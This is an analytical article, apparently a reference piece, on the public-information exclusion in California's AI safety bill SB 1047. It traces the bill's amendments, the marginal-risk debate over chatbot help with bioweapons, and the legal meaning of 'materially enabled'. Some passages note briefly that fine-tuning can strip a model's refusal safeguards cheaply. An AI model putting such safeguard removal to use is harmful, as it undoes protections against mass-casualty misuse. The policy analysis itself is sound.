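# The exclusion for publicly available information in California's SB 1047

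## The bill, its bioweapons provision and the objection it met

SB 1047, formally the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act, was a 2024 California bill on the safety of the largest AI models. Its author was Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco. The bill would have required companies that train such models to take precautions against a short list of catastrophes, including a biological weapon that causes mass casualties. The legislature passed it in August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it a month later.

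From June 2024, the bill's list of catastrophes excluded harms caused by information that the public could already find elsewhere. The exclusion related to an argument that skeptics had been making since 2023, before the bill existed, that a would-be bioterrorist could learn little from a chatbot that was not already on the internet.

Wiener introduced the bill on 7 February 2024. The Senate passed it 32–1 on 21 May, and the Assembly amended it three times between 5 June and 3 July, according to LegiScan's *CA SB1047* (2024). LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2024) lists two more amended versions, dated 19 and 22 August. The Assembly passed the bill 48–16 on 28 August, and the Senate accepted the changes 30–9 the next day, according to Tech Policy Press' *California Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024). The bill reached Newsom on 9 September, and he vetoed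 it on 29 September.

### What developers would have had to do

The duties fell only on developers of a "covered model". The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), defined this as a model whose training took more than 10^26 computing operations and cost more than $100 million at market prices for cloud computing. A model made by fine-tuning a covered model (training it further on new data) also counted if the fine-tuning took at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. The state's Government Operations Agency was to revise the operation thresholds by 2027 and every year after.

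No model then on the market met these thresholds. *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), an analysis that the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection wrote for legislators that June, put the most advanced models at roughly a tenth of the computing threshold. SB 1047 was therefore aimed at models that did not yet exist, and evidence about the chatbots of 2023 could only partly show whether the bill was needed.

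Before training a covered model, a developer had to protect the model against theft and misuse, build in the ability to shut down the copies the developer controlled, and write a safety and security protocol. The protocol set out how the developer would test for dangerous abilities, what safeguards it would use and when it would shut the model down. The developer had to follow the protocol, publish a redacted version and show the Attorney General the full version on request.

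A second set of duties applied before release. The developer had to assess whether the model was reasonably capable of causing or materially enabling a "critical harm", the bill's term for the listed catastrophes, and keep records of the tests detailed enough for outsiders to repeat them. It also had to take reasonable care to put safeguards in place, and it could not release the model if an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained. After release, the developer had to undergo yearly outside audits (from 2026), produce a yearly compliance statement signed by a senior officer, and report safety incidents within 72 hours.

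How much of this was new law is debatable. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024) pointed out that AI developers already owed reasonable care under ordinary negligence law, and described the bill largely as spelling out what that care meant for the biggest models. But the audits and the ban on release went further than a general duty of care usually does.

The Attorney General would have enforced the bill through civil suits. Brookings described the final version as allowing a suit only once critical harm was imminent or had happened, but the enrolled text allowed suits more broadly. It tied the main civil penalty to a violation that caused death, bodily harm, property damage or theft, or that posed an imminent threat to public safety, but it listed injunctions separately without that condition. A developer that skipped its protocol and caused no harm could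 therefore have faced a court order, but no penalty unless the lapse posed an imminent threat.

The bill capped the penalty for a first violation at 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and for later violations at 30 percent. For a model just over the $100 million threshold, the caps would be about $10 million and $30 million. Smaller penalties applied to companies that ran large computing clusters and failed to check their customers, auditors who broke the audit rules, and developers who retaliated against whistleblowers in breach of the Labor Code.

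### The four critical harms

The release ban and the duty of reasonable care both turned on the definition of critical harm, so whatever the definition left out, those duties left out too. It covered four kinds of event:

- "The creation or use of a chemical, biological, radiological, or nuclear weapon" with mass casualties as the result.
- Cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that cause mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage, where a model carries out the attack or gives precise instructions for it.
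- Mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from a model acting with little human oversight, where the same conduct by a human would be a serious enough crime.
- Other grave harms to public safety and security of comparable severity.

In each case, a covered model or a derivative of one had to have caused or "materially enabled" the harm. Unlike the cyberattack item, the weapons item had no alternative threshold based on dollars of damage, so an attack that shut down a city but killed and injured few people could have qualified only under the catch-all item, if at all. The weapons item also did not require "precise instructions", as the cyberattack item did, so vaguer help with a weapon could count. The definitions did not specify how many casualties were "mass casualties".

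The bill's duties concerned risk, so a developer had to judge before any attack occurred whether its model might help someone make a weapon. That judgment needs a point of comparison, because almost any source of biological knowledge, even a school textbook, might help a little.

### The objection

The argument began in July 2023, when Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, told Congress that AI could soon be misused to cause large-scale destruction, especially in biology. Amodei granted that much of biology is public knowledge, but testified that certain steps in making a weapon can't be learned from Google or a textbook. He expected AI systems to be able to fill in those steps within two or three years.

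The strongest version of the objection is that language models learn mostly from public text, so they can offer little about pathogens that a search engine does not, and that even complete written instructions are far from a weapon because the laboratory work is the hard part. On this view, since society already lives with libraries, journals and search engines, only the risk that AI models add could justify a law about them.

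On the first point, the fullest account from this period is Stephanie Batalis's *AI and Biorisk*, written for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and based on the tools available in the fall of 2023. Batalis gave examples of what beginners can learn without AI: American high-school students in Advanced Placement Biology genetically engineer bacteria in class, an international synthetic biology competition has drawn more than 75,000 participants, and universities and equipment makers post free videos on basic laboratory technique. She concluded that the barrier to scientific information is low even for novices, and that it was unclear whether chatbots gave any advantage over an internet search.

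"Unclear" does not mean "none", and Batalis also described what a chatbot might change. Someone working from the open internet has to find the sources, choose between them and combine them into a plan while learning the vocabulary. A chatbot can shorten every part of that. She also raised the possibility that people who had assumed such weapons were out of their reach might try once they believed a chatbot had brought them closer, regardless of how good its answers were.

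The point about laboratory work rests on research into actual weapons programs by Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley of George Mason University, who has interviewed former scientists from the American and Soviet programs. In Semafor's *Why AI-assisted bioterrorism became a top concern for OpenAI and Anthropic* (2023), she argued that each stage, from producing an agent to spreading it, takes different and highly trained specialists. Much of their knowledge is tacit, learned by doing and impossible to write down in full. Such knowledge matters more in biology than in other fields because living material is fragile. If state programs with money and staff struggled with this, a small group working from a chatbot's text should struggle more. Her argument is weaker as a forecast, because she accepted that AI might replace some of the specialists' work in time and denied only that it could replicate hands-on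 experience.

Rocco Casagrande, whose firm Gryphon Scientific spent more than 150 hours probing Anthropic's chatbot Claude for harmful biological knowledge, told Semafor that the results had worried him and that the models were better at science than he had expected. Anthropic declined to discuss the findings further. Readers in late 2023 therefore knew that an informed person was alarmed but could not see the evidence behind his alarm. The other side had a good deal of evidence about how weapons programs work but very little about what chatbots add.

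### Baseline, uplift and marginal risk

Email fraud illustrates three useful terms. Suppose a scammer can write 100 convincing emails a day by hand. That is the *baseline*, what a person can do by other means, without the model. With a chatbot, the scammer writes 1,000. The extra 900 are the *uplift*, the ability the model adds. Now suppose spam filters stop 99 of every 100 such emails, whether a person or a chatbot wrote them. One email a day got through before and ten get through now, so the *marginal risk*, the risk added to what already existed, is nine more emails a day reaching a victim.

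The numbers are invented, but they show how good defenses can reduce a large uplift to a small marginal risk. How serious the harm seems also depends on how the numbers are presented. Nine emails is a small number compared with 900, but the victims are receiving ten times as many as before.

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani et al., 2024) built the skeptics' case around marginal risk. The paper, which has 25 authors, appeared on 27 February 2024, three weeks after SB 1047 was introduced, and concerned open models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. It defined marginal risk as the extent to which such models increase intentional misuse beyond what closed models or older technologies, such as web search, already allow. It proposed testing any claim of danger in six steps: identify the threat, describe the existing risk, describe the existing defenses,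 give evidence of the risk the model adds, assess how hard that added risk would be to defend against, and state the assumptions.

Kapoor and colleagues then assessed seven published studies of misuse against this standard and found six incomplete. The biosecurity study had shown that open language models can produce accurate information about pathogens capable of causing pandemics. Kapoor and colleagues replied that the same information was on the internet, and judged that the study neither described the existing risk nor gave evidence of marginal risk. They cited two trials from early 2024 in which language models gave no significant gain over internet access alone. They considered it more important that access to information might not be a major barrier to an attack.

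The paper concluded that the research could not yet settle the marginal risk for bioweapons either way, and noted that a study can be incomplete without being mistaken. Its framework did show considerable marginal risk in another case, fake sexual images of real people.

The claim that only marginal risk justifies regulation is stronger than the one Kapoor and colleagues made. An earlier policy brief from the same group, which *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) summarizes, recommended considering marginal risk when deciding how to govern open models. But Kapoor and colleagues said outright that their framework could not by itself determine whether to release a model, because it did not weigh risks against benefits or cover unforeseen dangers. The claim also does not specify a baseline, and the choice of baseline can decide the answer. A model may add a lot of risk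 compared with web search but none compared with a rival chatbot already on sale.

The objection had two other weaknesses when applied to SB 1047. Its evidence came from existing models, while the bill covered models trained with about ten times the computing power, and Kapoor and colleagues themselves expected marginal risk to change as models improved. Its points about public information and laboratory skill were also in tension. If skill is the main obstacle, whether a fact is on the internet is a poor guide to how much a model helps, since a model might do most of its damage by coaching someone through public protocols they could not have carried out alone. A legal exception for public information addresses the point about public information but not the one about skill.

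### The first attacks on SB 1047 itself

The bill's early critics focused on other issues. In the week of its introduction, the policy analyst Dean Ball argued in Hyperdimensional's *California's Effort to Strangle AI* that it applied the precautionary principle to all AI development and effectively outlawed new open-source models. In April he argued more specifically, in Marginal Revolution's *Dean Ball on the new California AI bill (from my email)* (2024), that developers would have to guarantee that their models had no "hazardous capability", and that nobody can easily guarantee that a general-purpose tool will not be used for bad ends.

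"Guarantee" overstates what the draft required. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of the March version, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), a developer had to determine whether it could "reasonably exclude" a hazardous capability. A developer that could not do this could still train its model, with safeguards, as long as no unreasonable risk remained. Ball's underlying point still holds, because reasonably excluding every route to misuse is also hard.

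In *Blenders Versus Bombs*, Andrew Ng, a machine-learning researcher and educator, also objected to the hazardous-capability designation. He called it unreasonable and warned that it could make the builders of large models liable for what other people did with them. Yet a capability counted as hazardous only if the harm would be significantly more difficult to cause without access to a covered model, which is close to the test that Kapoor and colleagues were asking for.

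## From a comparison with and without the model to an exclusion for public information, February to July 2024

Ball and Ng had both attacked the term "hazardous capability", on which most duties in the early drafts depended. A covered model had such a capability if someone could use it to enable one of the listed harms, such as a mass-casualty biological weapon, and if that harm would be "significantly more difficult to cause without access to a covered model". The Senate passed this wording in May, according to the 5 June version of the bill, which shows the old text alongside its amendments. "Critical harm" then meant any catastrophe on the list, and the list had no exclusions.

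The developer therefore had to compare what an attacker could do with a covered model to what the same attacker could do without one, if they still had everything else, including search engines, libraries, helpful colleagues and smaller AI models. Suppose a biology graduate would need 24 months to make a weapon without a covered model. A model that cut this to 8 months would make a large difference and so have a hazardous capability, but one that cut it only to 23 months would not. The drafts set no figure for "significantly", so the developer, and perhaps later a court, would have had to judge whether a cut to 18 months was enough.

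The phrase "a covered model" partly settled which baseline to use, a question the skeptics' argument had left open. A company could not defend a dangerous covered model by pointing to a rival's equally dangerous one, because the comparison excluded both. But the baseline still included non-covered models, which were likely to improve. Help that only a covered model could give in 2025 might be available from a free, smaller model in 2027. That help would then no longer count as hazardous, even though more people could get it.

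The test also covered every kind of help a model could give. A model that coached a beginner through laboratory protocols could have a hazardous capability even if every protocol was online, provided the coaching made a weapon much easier to produce. Existing defenses also mattered, because the test concerned how hard the harm itself was to cause. Good advice on ordering DNA would make little difference if suppliers refused to fill the order. A rule based only on whether information was public could not account for the coaching or the suppliers.

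Developers could not pass the test just by training a model to refuse dangerous questions. The drafts counted abilities even if they emerged only after outside experts had modified the model to bring them out, and the listed modifications included removing safeguards. Such changes can require far less data than the original training. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection later noted that, according to leaked and possibly unreliable figures, OpenAI trained GPT-4 on 13 trillion tokens (fragments of text), while the behavior of OpenAI's models starts to change after fine-tuning on roughly 200,000.

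### Wiener's account of what the bill covered

Wiener presented the bill as a response to marginal risk. In *An Open Letter to the AI Community* (2024), dated 20 May, the day before the Senate vote, he wrote that the bill should address risks that go "significantly beyond what exists today with tools like Google". He credited the approach to researchers at Stanford and Princeton, where Bommasani and Kapoor worked. He argued that anyone can use a search engine to find out how to make a bomb, but that using AI to design a novel biological weapon, plan its most efficient use and escape accountability is a different matter.

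The letter did not quite match the draft. Wiener's baseline was the tools of 2024, while the draft's baseline would change as smaller models improved. He also wrote of "novel" weapons, but the draft covered any biological weapon that caused mass casualties, including one based on a long-studied pathogen.

This second difference matters because most of the dispute was about cases between Wiener's two examples, a bomb recipe and a novel weapon. The skeptics were mainly discussing a model that helps someone produce a known pathogen from published research. Wiener's examples don't settle that case because the first is too easy and the second too extreme. Under the draft, it could at least be decided by asking how much harder the attack would be without the model.

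Wiener called drafting the wording "a complex and difficult task" and asked readers for better language. He also conceded that the most powerful models of the day lacked the hazardous capabilities in question, that the next generation would probably lack them too, and that perhaps no model would ever have them. The Privacy Committee was slightly less sure about existing models, and thought it "possible, but unlikely" that GPT-4 could cause a critical harm.

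### The limited duty exemption

In these drafts, the comparison could exempt a model from most of the bill's requirements. A developer could claim a "positive safety determination" if it could show before training that its covered model would not have a hazardous capability. An April draft renamed this a "limited duty exemption".

Under the 5 June version, a developer had to take account of industry best practices and guidance from the National Institute of Standards and Technology and a new state office, the Frontier Model Division, before claiming the exemption. It could claim the exemption if the planned model would be no more capable in general than an existing model, either a non-covered model that "manifestly lacks hazardous capabilities" or a covered model that already had an exemption. The developer had to send the Division a certificate, under penalty of perjury, explaining the basis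 for its claim. A developer that made an honest mistake stayed within the law if it reported the error within 30 days of finishing training and stopped operating the model until it met the ordinary duties.

The hazardous-capability test determined which models were exempt from the main duties. Developers without an exemption could still train their models with safeguards, and the test also defined which dangers they should look for.

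MultiState's *California Narrows Its Model-Level AI Proposal* reported that Wiener's amendments of 5 June kept the main requirements, including the exemption, and changed some of the terms. A developer now had to give "reasonable assurance" that a model had no hazardous capability, rather than "reasonably exclude the possibility" of one. The bill specified that reasonable assurance meant less than full or practical certainty. This answered part of Ball's complaint that developers would have to guarantee the safety of their models.

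Another amendment changed the comparison so that a capability was hazardous if the harm would be significantly more difficult to cause without a covered model "that does not qualify for a limited duty exemption". The baseline now included covered models with an exemption, along with search engines and small models. On this logic, if the state accepts that a model is not hazardous, the help it gives is part of the ordinary background, and a new model should count as dangerous only for what it adds.

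The same amendments also enlarged the baseline in a less obvious way. Earlier drafts had covered models that developers could expect to perform as well as a 2024 model trained with more than 10^26 operations, even if they used less computing power. The 5 June version removed that provision and limited coverage to models that cost more than $100 million to train. Efficient or cheaper models that had been covered no longer were, so the help they provided became part of the baseline too.

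Because the baseline grew with each exempt model, small increases in capability could add up to a large one without any model failing the test. Suppose that each new exempt model cuts the time needed to make a weapon by 10 percent compared with the models before it, and that nobody considers 10 percent significant. After five such models, a 24-month project takes about 14 months. Each of the five could pass the test, although a single model that produced the whole reduction might well have failed it. The draft partly guarded against this by also requiring that an exempt model not "come close" to having a hazardous capability, allowing for a margin of safety. But the definition of a hazardous capability now depended on which models had exemptions, which in turn depended on whether those models had hazardous capabilities.

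### Why the Privacy Committee rejected the test

The new comparison stayed in the bill for about two weeks. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection took up the bill on 18 June and proposed in its analysis to remove both the exemption and the comparison.

Its case against the exemption started with a complaint from the California Chamber of Commerce, which opposed the bill. The Chamber argued that a developer has to train a model in order to test it, but could not train it without first establishing that the model qualified for the exemption. It called this a "catch-22" that prevented developers from training frontier models at all. That overstated the effect, since developers could train without an exemption. But the exemption was of little use before training, because developers had to show that the new model would be no more capable than an existing one, and few companies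 would spend over $100 million on a model with that expectation.

The committee also objected on principle to excusing some covered models altogether, because the bill assumed that models above a certain size were risky. Under the committee's amendments, every developer of a covered model would have to write a safety protocol and assess the model's risks, even if the developer could prove that the model added nothing to existing sources.

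The committee wrote that the drafters had made the comparison too broad, with unintended consequences. In its example, the bill might not cover an autonomous robot that goes on a stabbing spree, because the model's creator "could just as easily have picked up a knife".

The example is weaker than it looks because the item on autonomous AI in the 5 June version required at least $500 million in damage, which a stabbing spree would be very unlikely to reach. One person with a knife could not easily cause harm on that scale either. A better example might be an AI system that controls a dam and opens the gates during a storm, flooding the town below. An employee at the same controls could have opened them with no more effort, so the flood would not have been "significantly more difficult" to cause without the model.

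The committee was therefore right that the test suited some harms better than others. The test works when a model helps a person do something, because one can ask how the person would have managed alone, but it works badly when the model itself acts and no person wanted the harm. That is an objection to using the test for autonomous conduct, while biological weapons are mostly a case of a model helping a person. The committee dropped the comparison for both, although it could have kept it for weapons.

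The committee quoted the comparison without the words that Wiener had added on 5 June. Its objection applies to either version, since its points about the knife and the dam controls do not depend on which AI models are in the baseline. But the committee did not discuss the 5 June change, so it did not say whether exempt models belonged in the baseline.

### The first public-information exclusion

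The committee based its replacement for the comparison on what the bill's backers told it. Wiener and the sponsors (the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security California Action and Encode Justice) said the comparison was meant to address information that a model could provide but that people could easily find elsewhere, such as online. This aim was narrower than the one in Wiener's letter a month earlier, because marginal risk includes everything a model adds, and whether its information is available elsewhere is only one part of that.

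The committee drafted a clause to fit the modest aim. It removed the term "hazardous capability" and defined critical harm as any of the listed harms "caused or enabled by" a covered model or a derivative of one. It also contained the first version of the public-information exclusion, which excluded harms that resulted from information in a model's output if that information was "otherwise publicly accessible".

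The committee said the change narrowed an exemption, and it mostly did. The exclusion now applied only to information, so harms from a model's own actions, such as the dam, were no longer exempt just because a person could have done the same thing. The old test also required a model to make the harm significantly easier, while the June wording required only that it "enable" the harm, so an unpublished tip that saved an attacker one afternoon could arguably be enough.

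In one respect, though, the exclusion exempted more than the test it replaced. Suppose a crucial step in making a weapon is described in an obscure thesis that anyone may read but an attacker would almost certainly never find. A model that finds and explains the thesis could make an attack far easier, which would have counted as a hazardous capability in May. By the end of June, a developer could argue that the harm fell outside the bill because the information was publicly accessible. The proposed clause did not specify who had to be able to access the information or how much effort that could take, a gap the legislature addressed in August.

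A witness at the committee's hearing on 18 June unintentionally gave another example for which the two wordings would give different results. According to CalMatters' transcript of the hearing, *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2024), the witness represented a San Diego weather-forecasting company and feared liability if an arsonist used a forecast to choose a dry day for starting a wildfire. The witness admitted that the company's model was too small for the bill to cover, but a future one might be large enough.

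Under the old test, the answer would have been reassuring, because starting a disastrous fire in a dry California summer is not significantly more difficult without a specialized forecast. The new exclusion would apply to a regional forecast, which is available from many public sources, but it might not apply to the company's forecasts for thousands of microclimates, which the public may not be able to get elsewhere. For those, the company would have had to argue that the forecast did not "enable" the fire or that the risk was not unreasonable. Nobody at the hearing made the connection, although the committee was about to vote on the change.

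### The two flaws the committee admitted

The committee called its solution "imperfect" and gave two reasons. One was that advanced AI would in effect gain protections that the internet has under Section 230. Section 230, a provision of the federal Communications Decency Act of 1996, bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of material that someone else supplied. If a user posts instructions for a weapon on a forum, a victim generally cannot sue the forum's owner over the post. Under the exclusion, the developer of a model that repeated the post would have a comparable defense against SB 1047.

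The comparison with Section 230 is imperfect because that law blocks most civil claims over other people's posts, whatever state law the claimant relies on, while the exclusion would have removed a harm only from SB 1047. The bill preserved duties under other laws, so a victim could still have sued the developer for negligence. It was also unsettled in 2024 whether Section 230 protected the output of chatbots.

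The committee did not explain why the inheritance would be a mistake, but there is a good reason to think so. A common argument for Section 230 is that a forum or search engine cannot check everything that strangers write. AI developers, however, choose the training data, can test what the model produces and can train it to refuse. Repeating a dangerous text may do less harm when the text is already online, but it is no harder for the developer to prevent.

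The other flaw was that the public information might have come from another advanced AI. Suppose one company's model works out a new way to make a toxin more stable, and a user posts the answer online. If a second company's model later gives an attacker the same answer, its developer can cite the post to claim the exclusion. The first company can do the same if its model repeats the answer. A leak of dangerous information would thus make it easier for every later model to fall within the exclusion.

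The wording allowed an even shorter version of this loop. If two companies offered public chatbots that gave the same dangerous answer, each company could argue that the information was publicly accessible through the other's chatbot. The Senate's version had prevented that argument by excluding every covered model from the comparison. It had not prevented the argument based on the online post, because an attacker could read the post without access to any AI model.

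Wiener had committed to keep working on the clause's language, and the committee listed it among six areas for further work. The committee described the goal as "a narrow exemption" concerning the models' ability to produce information.

### The hearings and the next changes

At the hearing, Wiener accepted the committee's amendments and repeated that he would keep working on the areas covered in its analysis. He specifically mentioned the removal of the limited duty exemption, but nobody discussed the public-information exclusion. Bauer-Kahan, the committee's chair, said that the definition of critical harm had not been in dispute and that nobody had told her directly of any objection to the weapons item.

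The opponents' silence about the exclusion is weak evidence that they accepted it, because they had seen the amendments only shortly before the hearing. Ronak Daylami of the Chamber of Commerce told the committee that the Chamber was still reviewing them, and Bauer-Kahan apologized for the timetable. The opponents' objections concerned developers' liability for other people's misuse, the size thresholds, the shutdown requirement and the effect on innovation. The committee approved the bill 8–0, according to LegiScan, and the Assembly amended it on 20 June.

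The Assembly Judiciary Committee heard the bill on 2 July. CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Judiciary* (2024) records that Wiener accepted changes to enforcement and whistleblower protection, as well as "technical and clarifying amendments that flowed out of the Privacy Committee". Again nobody raised the exclusion. Ion Stoica, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, came closest to the skeptics' case in his testimony. He said that the bill addressed hypothetical risks with hypothetical tests, and he wanted the state to fund research into the risks first. He argued that evidence was lacking in general, but did not claim that chatbots merely repeat what is online. The committee approved the bill 9–1, and the Assembly amended it again the next day.

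The text of 22 August contained two further changes to the exclusion that were not in the Privacy Committee's proposal of 18 June. Information now had to be accessible "from sources other than a covered model", and a second exclusion dealt with models combined with other software. Both changes were most likely made on 3 July, the day after Wiener accepted the clarifying amendments. August is also possible, since the *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* lists a clarification of the public-information exclusion among that month's changes.

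| Version | Key wording | What fell outside the bill's concern |
|---|---|---|
| Senate version, May | "significantly more difficult to cause without access to a covered model" | Any harm that would be nearly as easy to cause with no covered model |
| 5 June | The same, but without a covered model "that does not qualify for a limited duty exemption" | Any harm that would be nearly as easy to cause with exempt and non-covered models |
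| Committee proposal, 18 June | Information "otherwise publicly accessible" | Harms from a model's output of public information |
| Added by 22 August, probably on 3 July | "from sources other than a covered model"; a model that "did not materially contribute" | Harms from information that is public outside covered models, and harms from combined software to which the model added little |

After the first addition, two covered chatbots could no longer serve as each other's public source. The addition did less about text that a covered model wrote and a user then posted online, because the clause did not specify whether the source was the model or the website. Output from non-covered models still counted as public information, so a covered model could fall within the exclusion if a smaller open-weight model gave the same dangerous answer. California returned to this gap in SB 53, its 2025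 law on frontier models.

The second addition solved a problem that the June amendments had created by defining a derivative of a covered model to include any copy "combined with other software". For example, someone might link a chatbot to a separate program for designing toxins, with the program doing all the chemistry and the chatbot only turning typed requests into commands. Read literally, the definition made this combination a derivative, so any harm it caused was a critical harm. The new exclusion removed such cases if the chatbot had added nothing material to the harm that the toxin program could do.

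That rule restored something like the original comparison with and without the model, but only for combined software. For a chatbot that gave advice directly, the exclusion still depended only on whether the information was public. The definition had no explicit test of how much the advice had helped until August, when "materially enabled" replaced "enabled".

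## The August 2024 wording: "ordinary person" and "materially enabled"

The word "materially" came into the bill through amendments that Wiener announced on 15 August. On 7 August the Assembly Appropriations Committee, which reviews what bills would cost the state, had put SB 1047 on its suspense file, a holding list of expensive bills that it decides in one batch without hearing testimony. According to FastDemocracy, a bill-tracking service, the committee passed SB 1047 with amendments on 15 August by 11 votes to 3. Amended texts followed on 19 and 22 August.

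Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's sponsors, explained 19 changes in the *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*. Most of them eased the requirements on developers. They limited civil penalties to cases of actual harm or an imminent threat, and removed the penalty of perjury and the planned Frontier Model Division. Developers now had to take "reasonable care" instead of giving "reasonable assurance". Other changes added requirements. Developers had to publish redacted safety protocols and audit reports, and auditors had to follow binding rules. Yearly audits would start in 2026 instead of 2028, according to CalMatters' *SB 1047* (2024), which collects the bill's successive versions.

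Calvin listed the two changes to the definition of critical harm last, under "Other Clarifications". One limited the public-information exclusion to information an ordinary person could get. The other limited critical harms to those the developer had caused or "materially enabled".

The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection drafted the exclusion in June, two months before the August concessions to industry. Calvin wrote that the bill "previously" had an exception for public information. The August amendment narrowed that exception, which was bad for developers.

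### The exclusion word by word

Under the California Legislature's final text, critical harm did not include harm from a model's output if the information in it was "reasonably publicly accessible by an ordinary person from sources other than a covered model". The version of 22 August is the same on this point.

The bill did not define **"reasonably,"** a word lawyers generally use to leave a judgment of degree to the court. Here it concerned how much effort access could take. The August wording made it much harder for a developer to call a thesis publicly accessible if the only copy sat in the basement of a university library. Access could still take some effort, so a book in most public libraries would probably have qualified even if no search engine could find its text.

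The words "publicly accessible" remained from the June wording. They covered information that people could get, whether or not the attacker had gotten it or ever would have. If an attacker learned a fact from a chatbot and the same fact was in a popular encyclopedia, the exclusion could apply even if the attacker had never opened the encyclopedia. The words also did not require lawful publication. If a thief posted a laboratory's confidential notes on a busy website, the notes would be publicly accessible.

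The clause did not specify when the information had to be public. A developer had to judge the risk before releasing a model, but by the time of an attack, secret information might have become widely available online, and a public website might have closed.

Calvin explained that the phrase "by an ordinary person" meant information did not qualify for the exclusion if only people with highly specialized skills could get it. His example was "the expert synthesis of obscure virology papers" to assemble and release a biological weapon, which he wrote would be a critical harm.

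Every paper in that example might be free to download, but an ordinary person would not know which ones mattered or how to combine them. Calvin was therefore treating access as including the ability to find and understand the material. A developer could have argued for the more literal reading that anyone with an internet connection has access to a paper, even if they cannot understand it. But "publicly accessible" already covered that kind of access, and courts usually avoid readings that make part of a statute redundant.

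Calvin called the change a clarification, and for the virology papers it partly was. Even under the June wording, the Attorney General could have argued that the combined plan was not public information because nobody had published it. The developer would have answered that every fact in it was public. The August wording strengthened the Attorney General's argument. The change went further for the thesis in the basement. If the thesis set out a crucial step in full, the August wording favored the state, where the June wording had favored the developer.

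Some people who followed the bill missed the change. In a comment on *My takes on SB 1047*, a post on the forum LessWrong, one reader objected to the frequent claim that the bill excluded all publicly accessible information. The reader quoted the clause and said a developer could still be liable over public information that an ordinary person could not have obtained. That is correct, although the developer would also have had to breach one of the bill's duties.

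The test was the same whoever the attacker was. Suppose a trained virologist used a model to summarize papers that she could easily have found and read herself. The exclusion would not have applied, because an ordinary person could not have done the same. A test that compared her abilities with and without the model would have favored the developer, because the model added little to them. If anything in the August text protected the developer in such a case, it was the word "materially".

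The phrase "from sources other than a covered model," which probably dates from July, prevented two developers of covered models from citing each other's chatbots as public sources. The final text also ruled out derivatives of covered models, so if a company released a covered model's weights and someone else posted an unmodified copy on a website, that copy did not count as a public source.

The definition of a derivative had a gap, however. One part of it covered copies fine-tuned with less than 3 × 10^25 operations, but only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million. Read literally, that part left out a copy that a hobbyist had fine-tuned for $1,000 to stop it refusing dangerous requests. This was probably a drafting mistake. The copy might still have counted as a covered model because of its original training, or as a derivative if the hobbyist had combined it with other software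 to build a website. If both arguments failed, a developer could have cited such a copy of its own model as a public source.

Models below the bill's thresholds still counted as sources, and the ordinary-person limit was weaker for them because someone who cannot combine a set of virology papers can still type a question into a free chatbot. If such a model could produce the synthesis in Calvin's example, an ordinary person could get it.

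### What "materially" added

The bill did not define "materially enabled", which replaced the plain "enabled" of the June definition.

The ban on releasing dangerous models changed at the same time. According to CalMatters, until 19 August it applied if there was an unreasonable risk that a model "can cause or enable" a critical harm. The new version said "will cause or materially enable". The change from "can" to "will" may have mattered as much as the addition of "materially". Suppose a model could guide a beginner through making a weapon, but its developer gave access only to 50 vetted hospitals. The model *can* enable a critical harm, but the chance that it *will* is small. Under the July wording, the developer might not have been allowed to release the model at all, while under the August wording it had a good case for doing so.

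Developers still had to assess whether a model was "reasonably capable" of causing or materially enabling a critical harm. This assessment therefore concerned the model's abilities, while the decision to release it also depended on how likely people were to misuse them. One passage, on the safety protocol's testing procedure, kept the old phrase "causing or enabling". This looks like an oversight, and it probably would have made little difference, because the definition of critical harm already required material help.

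The sponsors explained material help through tort law, the law of civil wrongs such as negligence. Calvin wrote that the amendment was not meant to override the ordinary standard, under which a developer is not responsible for a harm if access to its model didn't help the attacker. The sponsors' *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* predicted that judges would often look for a "but-for cause", which means asking whether the attacker would have caused the harm anyway without the developer's actions.

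These explanations can lead to different results. For example, the biology graduate needs 24 months to make a weapon alone and 8 months with a model. If the graduate would have kept going for the full 24 months, a strict but-for test might clear the developer, since the attack would have happened anyway, only later. Yet saving 16 months is surely material help in the everyday sense. A court could have avoided the problem by treating an attack 16 months later, with different victims, as a different harm. California courts also usually ask whether someone's conduct was a "substantial factor" in a harm, but a developer could not tell from that test how many months' saving is substantial.

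"Materially enabled" raises much the same difficulty as "significantly more difficult" in the Senate's version. The Privacy Committee had removed that comparison, and the new wording brought much of it back. But it avoided the committee's objection about autonomous machines. If an AI system controlling a dam opened the gates, it *caused* the flood, so nobody had to ask whether an employee could have opened them just as easily.

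But unlike the Senate version, the August wording gave no baseline. It did not specify whether to compare a model with a search engine, a smaller model, or a rival's equally capable model.

### More harms in one respect, fewer in another

In August, the phrase "ordinary person" narrowed the exclusion, so more harms could count as critical. "Materially enabled" had the opposite effect, because it raised the amount of help a model had to give. The table applies both wordings to four kinds of help, assuming in each case that a mass-casualty attack follows.

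| Help from the model | June wording | August wording |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions that anyone can find with a simple search | Not a critical harm | Not a critical harm |
| A synthesis of obscure papers that saves a year | Disputable | Critical harm |
| An unpublished tip that saves an afternoon | Arguably a critical harm | Probably not a critical harm |
| An unpublished method that saves a year | Critical harm | Critical harm |

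The August text was stricter about models that did a specialist's reading for an attacker and more lenient about models that gave trivial help. The net effect depended on which kind of help future models would mostly give, which nobody could know in 2024. The stricter part may well have mattered more for biological weapons, because a model trained on the scientific literature is more likely to offer a useful synthesis than a secret. Much of the August package can fairly be described as simply weakening the bill, but the changes to the exclusion also made the bill stricter in one respect.

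Both tests also had to be met. Calvin wrote that the synthesis of virology papers "would constitute a critical harm", but that was true only if the synthesis materially helped the attacker and the attack caused mass casualties. A summary that the attacker read but never used would not have qualified.

### Three exclusions with different tests

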